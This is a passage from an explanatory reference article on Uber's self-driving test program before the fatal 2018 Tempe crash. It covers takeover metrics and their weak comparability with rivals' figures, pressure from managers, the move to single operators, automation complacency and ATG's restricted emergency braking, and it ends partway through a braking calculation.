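# Uber's self-driving program in the months before the 2018 Tempe crash

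## The test program and how often its drivers had to take over

The American ride-hailing company Uber set up its Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) in Pittsburgh in 2015 to develop and test cars that need no driver. By March 2018 ATG employed more than 1,000 people and ran test cars on public roads in Pittsburgh, San Francisco, Toronto and the neighbouring Arizona cities of Tempe and Scottsdale. On the evening of 18 March one of those cars, driving itself through Tempe, struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Five days later the New York Times reported from internal documents that Uber's self-driving program had been struggling for months before the crash.

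### How the testing came to Arizona

Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, called self-driving cars an "existential threat" to the business, since a rival with no drivers to pay could charge less for a ride. The program began in February 2015, when Uber hired dozens of roboticists from Carnegie Mellon University, according to Anand's March 2017 BuzzFeed News article, *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*. Eighteen months later, Uber was carrying passengers around Pittsburgh with one employee at the wheel and a "copilot" beside them. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer and the program's fourth leader in under two years, then set the goal of running cars in San Francisco with nobody behind the wheel by January 2017. Engineers objected that this was too aggressive. In December 2016, Uber instead launched a copy of the Pittsburgh trial there,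 with two people in each car.

On the first day of Uber's San Francisco trial, one of the cars ran a red light. Uber blamed human error, but the Times reported two months later that the car had been driving itself. Uber had also begun the trial without the permit that California requires for such testing, and the state shut it down. The company sent some of the cars to Arizona, which did not ask developers to disclose how their cars performed. A few cars went back to San Francisco in March 2017, but Arizona became the centre of the testing. *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that Arizona remained the centre after a crash there that same month left a self-driving Uber on its side, and that the Tempe police did not fault Uber for the crash.

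The fullest description of the cars is in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency. The cars were Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicles to which ATG had added its own automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task on a given route. The system worked only on roads ATG had mapped beforehand. On those roads it changed lanes, overtook, turned and stopped at traffic lights without help, at up to 45 mph, day or night.

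The system was still in development, so a vehicle operator (usually called a "safety driver" in the press) sat in the driver's seat. ATG required operators to watch both the road and the system, keep their hands hovering over the steering wheel and a foot over the brake pedal, and take control in an emergency. Touching the brake, the accelerator or the wheel ended self-driving mode immediately. The system could also hand control back, with an audible alert. By the time of the crash, each takeover by an operator brought up two icons on a tablet for ten seconds. The operator pressed "Critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous and "Autonomy" if it had not, which usually meant that the car had just done something odd. Most of the confusion about ATG's record comes from failing to distinguish these two kinds of takeover.

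The crash happened on an 11.2-mile test loop that ATG's cars had already driven about 50,000 times. Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across N. Mill Avenue at 9:58 p.m., away from any crosswalk. The system had been driving for about 19 minutes. It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had cut its crews from two people to one the previous autumn, so the operator was alone in the car. She was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

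### The 13-mile target

As of March 2018, Uber's self-driving cars in Arizona had not met the company's goal of 13 miles per intervention, according to Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. Uber internally counted an intervention whenever the operator took control from the system. Jalopnik quoted at length from Daisuke Wakabayashi's Times article of 23 March, which drew on about 100 pages of company documents and on two unnamed people who knew Uber's operations in the Phoenix area. 12News, a Phoenix television station, also described the cars as struggling to meet the target. The actual average was below 13 miles, but Jalopnik did not report the figure.

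According to the same documents and people, the cars had trouble in construction zones and next to tall vehicles such as articulated lorries. A car meant to carry paying passengers around Phoenix would encounter both every day.

Sources differ on the size of the Arizona operation. The Times reported about 150 cars and 400 employees in the Phoenix area. The NTSB counted 40 cars, 254 operators and 16 supervisors at the Tempe centre, plus an unspecified number of administrative staff. The staff figures are consistent if about 130 administrative and other employees also worked in the area. The car figures are harder to reconcile. Either another 110 vehicles were kept elsewhere around Phoenix, or the counts came from different dates. ATG also tested in Scottsdale, but the NTSB lists no separate office there. The NTSB's numbers are safer to use for Tempe because investigators tied them to one site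 at the time of the crash.

### Why the comparison with Waymo and Cruise is weak

The Times compared Uber's 13 miles with figures that two competitors had filed with California. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, drove 352,545 miles autonomously in California in the year to November 2017, as The Robot Report noted, and reported 63 disengagements, or one in nearly 5,600 miles. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had 105 disengagements in 127,516 miles, according to The Drive, or one in about 1,200. Waymo's figure is about 430 times Uber's, but for several reasons this doesn't mean that Uber's cars were 430 times worse.

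The biggest problem with comparing the two numbers is that they count different events. California's definition, which VentureBeat quoted in full, covered the end of self-driving mode when the technology failed or when "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the driver to take over. It did not cover takeovers for comfort or at the end of a route. Uber's internal count was much wider, and the company told Anand that it could include cases in which the car returned control to its driver towards the end of a trip. Google stated in its 2016 filing that its cars left self-driving mode "many thousands" of times a year for routine reasons, and it did not count those. A later company paper, *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), also notes that California's term included only "certain safety-relevant disengagements".

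The *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes the old rule differently, as requiring companies to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones. Neither the formal definition nor Google's practice fits that description.

Companies filing under the same California rule also seem to have interpreted it very differently. For 2017, The Drive listed 208 miles per disengagement for Nissan, 41 for Baidu, 4.6 for Nvidia and 1.3 for Mercedes-Benz. Taken literally, the filings would make Waymo's cars more than 4,000 times better than Mercedes-Benz's. Some of that difference must come from what each company chose to log. The number of disengagements also depended heavily on the person in the driver's seat. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) includes an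 analysis of the 2022 and 2023 filings. Human drivers initiated 86 percent of those disengagements on average, some purely out of caution, and only 4 percent of the reports had a distinct description of what had happened.

Companies also tested on different roads. Kyle Vogt, who ran Cruise, stressed that its cars were learning in dense parts of San Francisco while other companies kept to easier suburban streets, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Robot Cars Need Little Human Help as GM Makes Big Leap* (2018). An Uber spokesman told the Times that the rate depends on the type of road, the kind of test and how engineers have configured the software. That is true, but the wide streets around Phoenix are about as easy as American city driving gets, so the difference in roads probably made Uber's rate look better, at least against Cruise's.

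No better data was publicly available to correct the comparison. Arizona required no reports, and Uber had not been testing in California long enough to have to file one there.

### The 2017 leak as a worked example

A year before the crash, Johana Bhuiyan of the technology site Recode obtained internal Uber figures that, unlike the 13-mile figure, measured the same cars in the same week in more than one way. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* explained the three running averages Uber kept. The first was miles per intervention of any kind. The second was miles per critical intervention, meaning a takeover to avoid a situation that could have caused harm or damage. SiliconANGLE gave the threshold as hitting a person or causing more than $5,000 of damage. The third was miles per "bad experience", such as harsh braking.

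In the week ending 8 March 2017, 43 cars drove 20,354 miles. They averaged 0.8 miles per intervention and, in the figures that MyJoyOnline reproduced, 196 miles per critical intervention, the kind that prevents an accident. Dividing the mileage by each average gives roughly 25,000 interventions that week, of which about 104, or one in 245, were critical.

The rivals' latest filings at that point covered 2016. Waymo reported one disengagement per 5,128 miles. *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017) gives Cruise's rate as 18.5 per 1,000 miles, or one per 54 miles.

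| Uber's measure, March 2017 | Uber's miles per event | Against Waymo (5,128 miles) | Against Cruise (54 miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interventions | 0.8 | Waymo about 6,400 times better | Cruise about 68 times better |
| Critical interventions | 196 | Waymo about 26 times better | Uber nearly 4 times better |

The gap with Waymo is 245 times larger when all of Uber's interventions are counted instead of only the critical ones, and the choice also reverses the order of Uber and Cruise. Neither row quite matches California's category, which was narrower than "all interventions" but wider than "critical", since a company had to report a failure of the technology even when nobody was in danger. Under California's rules, Uber's figure would have been between 0.8 and 196 miles. The 26-fold gap with Waymo is therefore best read as a rough minimum. Uber's critical figure had varied in the preceding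 weeks, from 125 miles to 50, then 160, then 115, before it reached 196. In the worst of those weeks the gap would have been about 100-fold.

The three averages moved differently. Miles per critical intervention rose, unevenly, while miles per intervention fell from 0.9 to 0.8 between late January and early March, and miles per bad experience fell from 4.5 to 2. Depending on which average they chose, an outsider could have used the same leak to report that the program was improving, staying about the same or getting worse.

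Anand had a separate internal report, covering only Arizona in the week of 5 March, that gives some idea of how much the intervention rate depended on the road. The cars averaged 0.67 miles per intervention on Scottsdale Road, a straight multi-lane street. On a loop at Arizona State University they averaged 1.3 miles, and drove 449 miles without a critical intervention. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who advised the federal government on automation, told Anand that one week of figures could not support firm conclusions and that the operators seemed to be stepping in regularly out of caution. He said a company would need consistently far better numbers before removing the operators.

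The leak also suggests what kind of intervention the 13-mile target in the 2018 article referred to. Uber was already averaging 196 miles per critical intervention in March 2017, so it would have made no sense to aim for 13 a year later. Unless Uber had redefined its terms, the target almost certainly covered interventions of every kind, most of them harmless. If so, the goal was a sixteenfold improvement on the earlier 0.8 miles, and the cars may have improved substantially and still fallen short.

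The 430-fold ratio should therefore be dropped. It compares a California figure for safety-related events with an Arizona figure that was a missed target and probably covered every kind of takeover. Uber's cars actually averaged fewer than 13 miles between takeovers, which would make the ratio larger, but counting the same kinds of events in both states would make it smaller, probably by much more.

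Uber was still very likely well behind Waymo, even if we set the ratio aside. By March 2018 Waymo was testing cars with no safety driver in Chandler, another Phoenix suburb, while Uber's cars had trouble driving beside lorries. Even the low end of the 2017 gap puts Uber behind, as one would expect from the companies' histories. Google had been testing since 2009, and its cars drove over 635,000 miles in 2016 alone. Engadget (2017) put Uber's total at about 20,000 miles before California stopped its trial. Morris went further in 2018, writing that Uber's cars had failed more often than competitors' for over a year before the crash. That is fair if the competitor is Waymo, but the comparison with Cruise depends on the measure and the date. Uber looks better on critical interventions in early 2017, but Cruise had far surpassed that level by the end of the year.

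### What a count of takeovers rewards

Even a perfectly uniform count would have been a poor guide to whether the testing was safe. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat the car and its human supervisor as one combined system. The danger to other people then depends on a product:

unhandled failures per mile = (failures of the automation per mile) × (share of failures that the supervisor does not handle)

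Uber's 2017 figures show what this means in practice. At about 104 critical situations a week, operators who dealt successfully with 999 out of every 1,000 would still let one through roughly every ten weeks. (The 999 is an illustration. Nobody has published the real share.)

A count of takeovers reveals little about how safe a test program is. A developer can lower the count by improving the software, which makes the testing safer, or by having operators wait longer before they step in, which adds risk and leaves the software unchanged. A company whose managers, investors or regulators judge it by miles per takeover therefore has a reason to tolerate risk, and a company that tells its operators to take over at the first doubt will look worse. Jalopnik's summary of the Times article includes no example of Uber's managers telling operators to hold back. According to the summary, Uber encouraged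 the operators who carried customers to take over for things as small as a sharp turn, which would have raised the count.

Koopman and Osyk also make a point more relevant to the Tempe crash, that people get worse at catching the automation's failures as those failures become less frequent. An improvement from 0.8 miles between takeovers towards 13 leaves the operator with longer stretches in which nothing happens.

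Uber's crash record is weak evidence of how safely its software drove, because operators were constantly taking over and the cars covered few miles. The NTSB found 37 crashes and incidents involving ATG's cars in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting Herzberg's death. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In only two did the test car hit something. One time it hit a bent bollard, and the other time it hit a parked car after the operator swerved away from oncoming traffic. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, note that severe outcomes are so rare that demonstrating safety statistically takes hundreds of millions of miles. At its March 2017 pace, Uber was driving about one million a year.

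### What California requires now

The companies that did best on California's count also came to reject it. In January 2020 Vogt called it "a myth" that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. A DMV spokesman told Claims Journal (2020) that the state did not intend the reports for comparing companies. The state kept collecting the reports, and the final set, for the year to November 2025, covered more than nine million test miles.

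On 28 April 2026, California adopted rules that drop the disengagement report on the grounds that it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Developers must instead report takeovers that follow a system failure, along with hard braking, collisions, miles travelled and any time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane. Some provisions take effect in stages, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

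The change excludes the precautionary takeovers that raised counts like Uber's, but which takeovers must be reported depends heavily on the meaning of "failure". The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines it as a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably, including cases in which its performance is "degraded or inhibited". On the night of the Tempe crash, ATG's system logged no sensor or system failure, although it misclassified Herzberg until the moment of impact. If an attentive operator had braked in time, the 2026 rule might not have required Uber to report the takeover.

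## Pressure from managers and the move to one driver

Dara Khosrowshahi, who replaced Kalanick as Uber's chief executive in August 2017, considered closing ATG before concluding that it had long-term value, according to Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, a summary of the Times article. He planned to visit Phoenix in April 2018, and Jalopnik reported that Uber meant to drive him through difficult, unpredictable road conditions without a single intervention. Uber's cars were falling short of their target of 13 miles per intervention, and even a car that met it would have had slightly less than a 50% chance of covering ten miles without one, if interventions fell at random. Uber also intended to open a self-driving car service in Arizona by December. Khosrowshahi cancelled the visit after the crash, though Morris noted that Uber told the Times the crash was not the reason.

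Julie Bort's November 2018 investigation for Business Insider, based on internal emails and interviews with seven current and former employees, has the most detail on how ATG's managers responded. Her sources said that Eric Meyhofer, who ran ATG, and his senior team feared for the program and wanted to impress Khosrowshahi with what staff called "Dara's ride". In November 2017, a member of the product team sent engineers a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride at a big year-end demonstration. The cars had averaged one every 2 miles that March, or about five in a ten-mile ride. Engineers told Bort that, with software this immature, smoothing the ride meant making the car ignore some of what it detected. Two days after the document went out, other ATG engineers restricted the car's emergency manoeuvres. They said they did so for safety, and the timing alone does not show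 that the comfort goal was the reason.

Several of Bort's sources also blamed bonuses paid for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received them and that it had since ended them. In its safety report, the company conceded that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Business Insider took this to refer to miles driven without human help, a measure that rewards operators for not intervening.

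At a staff meeting a week after the article appeared, Meyhofer called it sensational. Khosrowshahi said that it was not a true reflection of ATG but also that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *'We have screwed up'*. None of these accounts reports that Khosrowshahi ordered a smoother ride or faster testing. He had reportedly been too busy with Uber's main business to give ATG much attention, so the pressure seems to have come from managers guessing what he wanted. The NTSB's findings mention neither the planned ride nor the launch date. The claim that the ride and the date shaped the testing is based on unnamed employees and on internal documents that reporters described.

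Uber's test mileage rose steeply before the crash. The total passed one million miles in September 2017, two million by December and three million before the crash. Uber drove the third million at roughly 80,000 miles a week, about four times the pace of March 2017. Ryan Kelley, a former operator in Pittsburgh, told CityLab (2018) that he had no mileage goal but felt pressure from some managers to cover distance and skip breaks. He later said in Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture* that in December 2017 this pressure extended to bathroom breaks. Uber said that operators could take short breaks whenever they needed them. Kelley had a grievance against the company, which had dismissed him in January 2018 for letting a car roll through a stop sign, which he disputes.

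Uber spokesman Matt Kallman responded publicly to the Times, calling safety "our primary concern every step of the way", as Gonzalez reports in *Uber's Autonomous Cars Struggled Before Arizona Crash, Report Says*. Another spokesperson told CityLab that miles per intervention did not measure the overall safety of the testing. That is correct, but it does not address the employees' complaint that managers cared too much about such numbers.

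### Two groups of test drivers become one

The Times described two groups of test drivers in the Phoenix area with nearly opposite instructions. One group put the cars through "stress" situations that would have ended in a crash if the driver had not stepped in. The other carried customers and took over early to keep the ride smooth. Engineers learn most about a system's limits when the driver lets it run for as long as is safe, so taking over early for a passenger's comfort hides the system's faults.

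Uber merged the groups around October 2017 as it prepared for the driverless service, and cut its crews to one person at the same time. Much of the fleet then drove just to accumulate miles and data. ATG stopped carrying passengers in November, according to the NTSB. CityLab wrote in March 2018 that some cars still picked people up, but the NTSB's account is safer to rely on. The product team's limit on bad experiences also dates from November, so its immediate use was for demonstrations.

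The merger also makes progress toward the 13-mile target harder to interpret. Once operators no longer had customers to keep comfortable, they had less reason to take over, so miles per intervention would have risen even if the software had stayed the same. Without separate figures for the two groups, it is impossible to tell how much of any improvement that winter came from the cars driving better.

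### From two operators to one

Until autumn 2017, every ATG car in self-driving mode carried two people. The operator in the driver's seat watched the road, ready to take over. An "event tagger" in the passenger seat used a laptop to follow the car's path and note anything unusual, such as an unexpected manoeuvre. ATG then mounted a tablet in the centre of the dashboard, which limited note-taking while the car was moving to one or two touches. During September and October, ATG gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. The operator in the Tempe crash had begun her training as a tagger, and ATG switched her to the solo role on 25 October.

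ATG told the NTSB that moving to one driver was an operational decision that let it run more test cars, and that the tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* pointed out that the same two employees could now cover twice the miles. Uber gave CityLab a somewhat different explanation, saying that staff could annotate each intervention from the car's logs once it was back at base. But ATG instructed operators to record events on the tablet as soon as driving conditions allowed, which suggests that the logs alone were not enough.

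Some employees warned managers that a person working alone would find it harder to stay alert for hours. According to Matousek, Uber replied that it had made the change "slowly" and that the second employee had been there to collect feedback, not to ensure safety. Kelley remembered the job differently, saying that the person in the passenger seat kept the driver stimulated and watched the pavements for anyone about to step out. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a passenger with no formal safety duty can still shout a warning.

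The NTSB agreed with the employees. It accepted that the tablet had simplified the notes but found that the remaining operator had more to do than before and now had to look away from the road to do it. It also found that ATG had removed a safety redundancy by taking away the second person, who could spot hazards and served as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities.

The added work does not explain the Tempe crash. The operator told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet just before the impact, but according to its records she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The absence of a second operator matters more, because someone in the passenger seat would probably have noticed her phone long before the car reached Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. A second person who saw Herzberg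 might have got the driver to brake within that time, but this is far from certain.

### Miller's warning and the crash record

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in ATG's testing-operations group, emailed Meyhofer and six other executives and lawyers. He wrote that some operators lacked proper training or vetting and proposed putting a co-driver back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018). He left Uber that month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reports that The Information published the 890-word email in December, after checking its claims with current and former employees. Business Insider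 had already described an email, possibly the same one, in which a lead safety driver complained to Meyhofer about one-person crews a couple of days before the crash.

Cycling Weekly's *Uber warned of self-driving car dangers days before cyclist's death* quotes Miller as writing that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February" and that Uber should not be "hitting things every 15,000 miles".

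Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with ATG's records, which list 37 self-driving crashes and incidents in a year and a half. Damage nearly every other day would mean about 13 cases in February alone. One collision per 15,000 miles would mean that Uber's cars hit something about 200 times in three million miles, but the records contain only two such cases. Miller blamed operators as well as the technology, so he was probably also counting cars under manual control and minor scrapes such as kerb strikes. Alternatively, the list ATG gave investigators may have been incomplete. Until someone resolves this, Miller's figures are not a reliable crash rate for the self-driving software.

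Uber's test cars may also have contributed to some of the crashes in which other vehicles struck them. Of those 33 crashes, 25 were rear-end collisions. Former operators said the cars often braked for no good reason, which makes such collisions more likely. The NTSB did not report in its summary how many of the 25 followed needless braking.

Miller also wrote that operators had to take control every one to three miles, according to a paraphrase in the trade publication Smart Cities Dive. If so, the cars had improved only a little from 0.8 miles a year earlier and were still far short of 13 miles.

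### Automation complacency in a car that often needed help

The NTSB called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor an automated system less closely when it usually works. Researchers have found it in settings such as air traffic control and simulated industrial plants. Complacency gets worse as failures become rarer, so it seems at first an odd explanation for distraction in cars that needed help every few miles.

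The operator had completed the 11.2-mile crash route 73 times in self-driving mode, or about 818 miles. At one takeover per 13 miles, she would have taken over about 63 times. This is only an illustration, because 13 miles was a target, not a rate for that route. At one takeover every one to three miles, the rate attributed to Miller, she would have taken over roughly 270 to 820 times.

The loop was probably easier than either figure suggests. A former operator on the route told CityLab that "an hour or two hours" could pass without a takeover. At the crash car's pace of about 23 minutes per lap, an hour covered nearly 29 miles. Uber had fired him for using his phone in a moving car, so he had a motive to describe the job as numbing. But his account is specific to the route, and the crash car had gone 19 minutes since its last takeover, when the operator took control within three seconds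 of an alert.

The reasons for the takeovers matter more than their number. In March 2017, only about one takeover in 245 was critical. If that ratio still held, the chance that any of the 63 was critical would have been less than one in four. If critical takeovers had instead stayed at one per 196 miles, she would have faced about four. Either way, nearly all the mistakes she saw the car make would have been harmless.

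Harmless mistakes may even encourage trust. The same former operator said that the car sometimes braked for steam rising from a pothole. Someone who regularly sees the car overreact learns to expect that, and is poorly prepared for it failing to react. He described the resulting thought as "if anything happens, the car is going to react". J. Christian Gerdes, a Stanford engineer, contrasted this with an early form of cruise control that could not detect stationary vehicles. It failed often and in the same way, so its drivers knew exactly when to be ready to brake, whereas Uber's operators saw frequent failures without a predictable pattern.

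The video of the operator only partly fits the NTSB's diagnosis. She looked down towards her phone for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving, or 34 percent of the time. On the lap before the crash, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same section of N. Mill Avenue. In the last three minutes before the impact, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. The final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five.

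The operator's inattention was a choice she made before setting off, not just a lapse during a dull drive. Streaming records show a television programme playing from 9:16 p.m., a few minutes before the car reached a public road. The NTSB described the 26.5-second look as deliberate and ruled out fatigue. Complacency can explain why watching a programme seemed safe to her after 73 runs of the same loop, but it does not make her choice a lapse that any operator would have had.

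### The cabin cameras

ATG had a camera pointing at the driver's seat but rarely looked at the video. Managers told the NTSB that they made spot-checks infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and ATG kept records only of the checks that found one. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught at least 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and there may have been more violations because they mostly checked after reports. ATG dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the other nine.

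Uber told CityLab that it had a "zero-tolerance policy" on using devices in a moving car. NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists any physical use of a phone while operating a test car in the most serious of three disciplinary levels, which meant dismissal. Half of the operators ATG caught still kept their jobs. This supports Miller's complaint that ATG kept operators on after repeated infractions, although nine dismissals in eleven months suggest that managers took some cases seriously.

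The NTSB concluded that the move to one operator made the weak oversight worse. ATG relied on operators to report themselves and each other. A tagger sat beside the driver for the whole trip, but a colleague in another car could catch only what was visible in passing. Jalopnik's summary of the Times article includes two such cases. A colleague spotted one operator asleep at the wheel, and someone saw another air-drumming as the car went through an intersection. A phone low on the centre console would have been much harder to see from outside.

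No colleague reported the Tempe operator, and investigators found no evidence that ATG had reviewed any video of her before the crash. She had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, when ATG moved her to the solo role. The award's criteria were professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

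## How emergency braking was switched off or restricted

With one operator in each car and little supervision of that person, ATG relied on the operator to brake in an emergency. The car had two automatic systems that could brake, Volvo's and ATG's own, and neither braked hard before it hit Herzberg. News reports usually explained this by writing that Uber had disabled emergency braking. That phrase runs together three design decisions:

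- Whenever ATG's system was driving, it switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB), a factory-fitted function that brakes by itself when a collision is close.
- ATG's system held back its own braking for one second after detecting an emergency.
- After that second, ATG's system braked hard only if this would prevent the collision. It did not brake hard just to soften the impact.

### Switching off Volvo's system

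Volvo's collision-avoidance package, City Safety, warned the driver of a coming collision and braked if the driver did nothing. The version in the crash car could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals, and could avoid or soften collisions with people at speeds of up to 43 mph. It worked normally whenever a person was driving. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Volvo gave ATG access to its driver-assistance functions so that they would switch off automatically when ATG's system took over. The airbags and seat-belt tensioners stayed on.

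Volvo and ATG gave investigators two reasons for not running both systems at once. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread the other's signals. Volvo had also not designed the car's brake module to prioritize one command over the other if both systems tried to brake.

### ATG's own braking rules

ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which preventing a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or an increase in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³, a rate engineers call "jerk". At 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to go from zero to 7 m/s². The Tempe police calculated that the car could brake harder, averaging 0.92 g on that stretch of road.

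When the system detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. ATG called this action suppression. The operator could take over during that second, but the system gave no alert when the delay began, so the operator had to notice the hazard unaided. ATG said it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

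If the hazard remained after the one-second delay, the system calculated whether braking within the same two limits would prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

Together, these rules rarely allowed hard braking. By definition, braking within the limits could not resolve an emergency. One second later, a car travelling at 45 mph would be 20 metres closer to the hazard, so braking within the limits could be enough only if the hazard had moved or the system had misjudged it. If someone really was in the way and stayed there, the rules would nearly always lead to the alert and the gradual slowdown.

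### When each decision became public

The disabling of Volvo's system became public first, about a week after the crash. A spokesman for Aptiv, which supplied the Volvo's radar and camera, told Bloomberg that Uber had disabled the car's standard collision-avoidance technology. Claims Journal carried the story on 27 March 2018. TTNews' *Uber Disabled Volvo’s Safety System Before Fatality, Aptiv Says* reported that Aptiv did not want its equipment blamed and that Uber declined to comment. It added that Uber may have been following standard practice by disabling other technology while testing its own.

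The Times covered the disabled braking in May, in a story 1News republished as *Here's why the self-driving Uber car wiped out a pedestrian* (2018). The paper's 23 March article, *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*, reported on takeovers and solo drivers, not the braking.

The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, published on 24 May 2018, confirmed that Volvo's functions were off. In a separate passage, it cited Uber's statement that emergency braking was "not enabled" under computer control, to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. That reason applied to ATG's own system, but journalists attached it to Volvo's. Fortune's *Uber Self-Driving Car Saw Pedestrian But Still Didn’t Stop in Fatal Crash* (2018) did so explicitly, and 1News reported that a "built-in" system had been disabled for a smoother ride. This error made the decision to turn off Volvo's functions look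 like a choice of comfort over safety, when it was about radar and brake hardware.

Business Insider reported in November 2018 that ATG engineers had restricted the car's emergency manoeuvres a year earlier. Details of the one-second delay and the rule against braking only to soften a collision became public on 5 November 2019, when the NTSB released more than 400 pages of documents. *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* (Beene and Levin, 2019) covered the release. The NTSB adopted its final report two weeks after releasing the documents.

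| | Preliminary report, May 2018 | Final report, November 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| First detection of Herzberg | About 6 seconds before impact | 5.6 seconds |
| Emergency recognised | 1.3 seconds before impact | 1.2 seconds |
| Threshold for an emergency | Braking above 6.5 m/s² | Braking above 7 m/s², or build-up above 5 m/s³ |
| ATG's emergency braking | Not enabled | Held back for one second, then used only to prevent a collision |
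| Alert to the operator | System not designed to give one | None at first, then one 0.2 seconds before impact |

The changes in timing are small. The more important correction is that ATG had put strict conditions on its emergency braking rather than turning it off, although the result in Tempe was much the same.

The final report also reversed two points that had favoured the operator. The NTSB had initially relayed her statement that neither of her phones was in use before the crash, but streaming records contradicted it. The agency had also described the place where Herzberg crossed as not directly lit. Investigators who visited at night found that the streetlights would have let an attentive driver see her.

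### The last 5.6 seconds

The NTSB reconstructed this sequence from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
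| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds and gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

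The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, when she was about 10 feet out from the median and the car was 350 feet away. After the crash, the chip maker Mobileye ran its own software on the police video, played on a television monitor, and announced that it had detected her one second before impact. That result has little bearing on what went wrong, because ATG's system had detected her much earlier but failed to predict her path.

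The system predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and the typical goal of that kind of object. Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. She was crossing the road throughout, but the system kept reclassifying her before it could infer this from her earlier positions.

The goals that the system assigned to objects also did not help it predict that Herzberg would cross the road. The system expected anything it classified as a vehicle or a bicycle to travel along its lane, so at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact it predicted that she would continue along the left lane, parallel to the car. It gave unknown objects no goal and assumed they would stay where they were. It did not assume that pedestrians away from a crosswalk would cross. It could still predict a crossing from a person's measured movement,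 but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

ATG knew that people jaywalked. It trained operators to watch for them, partly by sending motorised dummies into the operators' path on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers during testing.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. It treated her as stationary, so it chose the side she was walking towards. By 1.2 seconds the manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the one-second delay began. The car was already slowing, mainly for a planned right turn at the next intersection. The NTSB could not determine whether the gradual emergency slowdown had started before the operator took the wheel.

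The log only partly supports an explanation that The Information published in May 2018. Meyer (2018), in *Uber Reportedly Knows Why*, summarised it as a fault in the software that decides whether to avoid an object. Pullen (2018), in *Uber’s Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*, described it as essentially a matter of fine tuning, with the car deciding that "it didn't need to react right away". The car did fail to react, but the log suggests that the software repeatedly misjudged Herzberg's path. Fine tuning would probably not have fixed software that discarded her earlier positions each time it changed her label.

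### What braking at once would have achieved

The logged figures allow a rough estimate of how fast the car would have hit Herzberg if ATG's system had started braking as soon as it recognised the emergency. The calculation is this reference's own, not the NTSB's.

At 1.2 seconds the car was doing 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. If braking builds up from zero at 5 m/s³, then after *t* seconds:

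speed = 19.3 − 2.5*t*²

distance = 19.3*t* − 0.83*t*³

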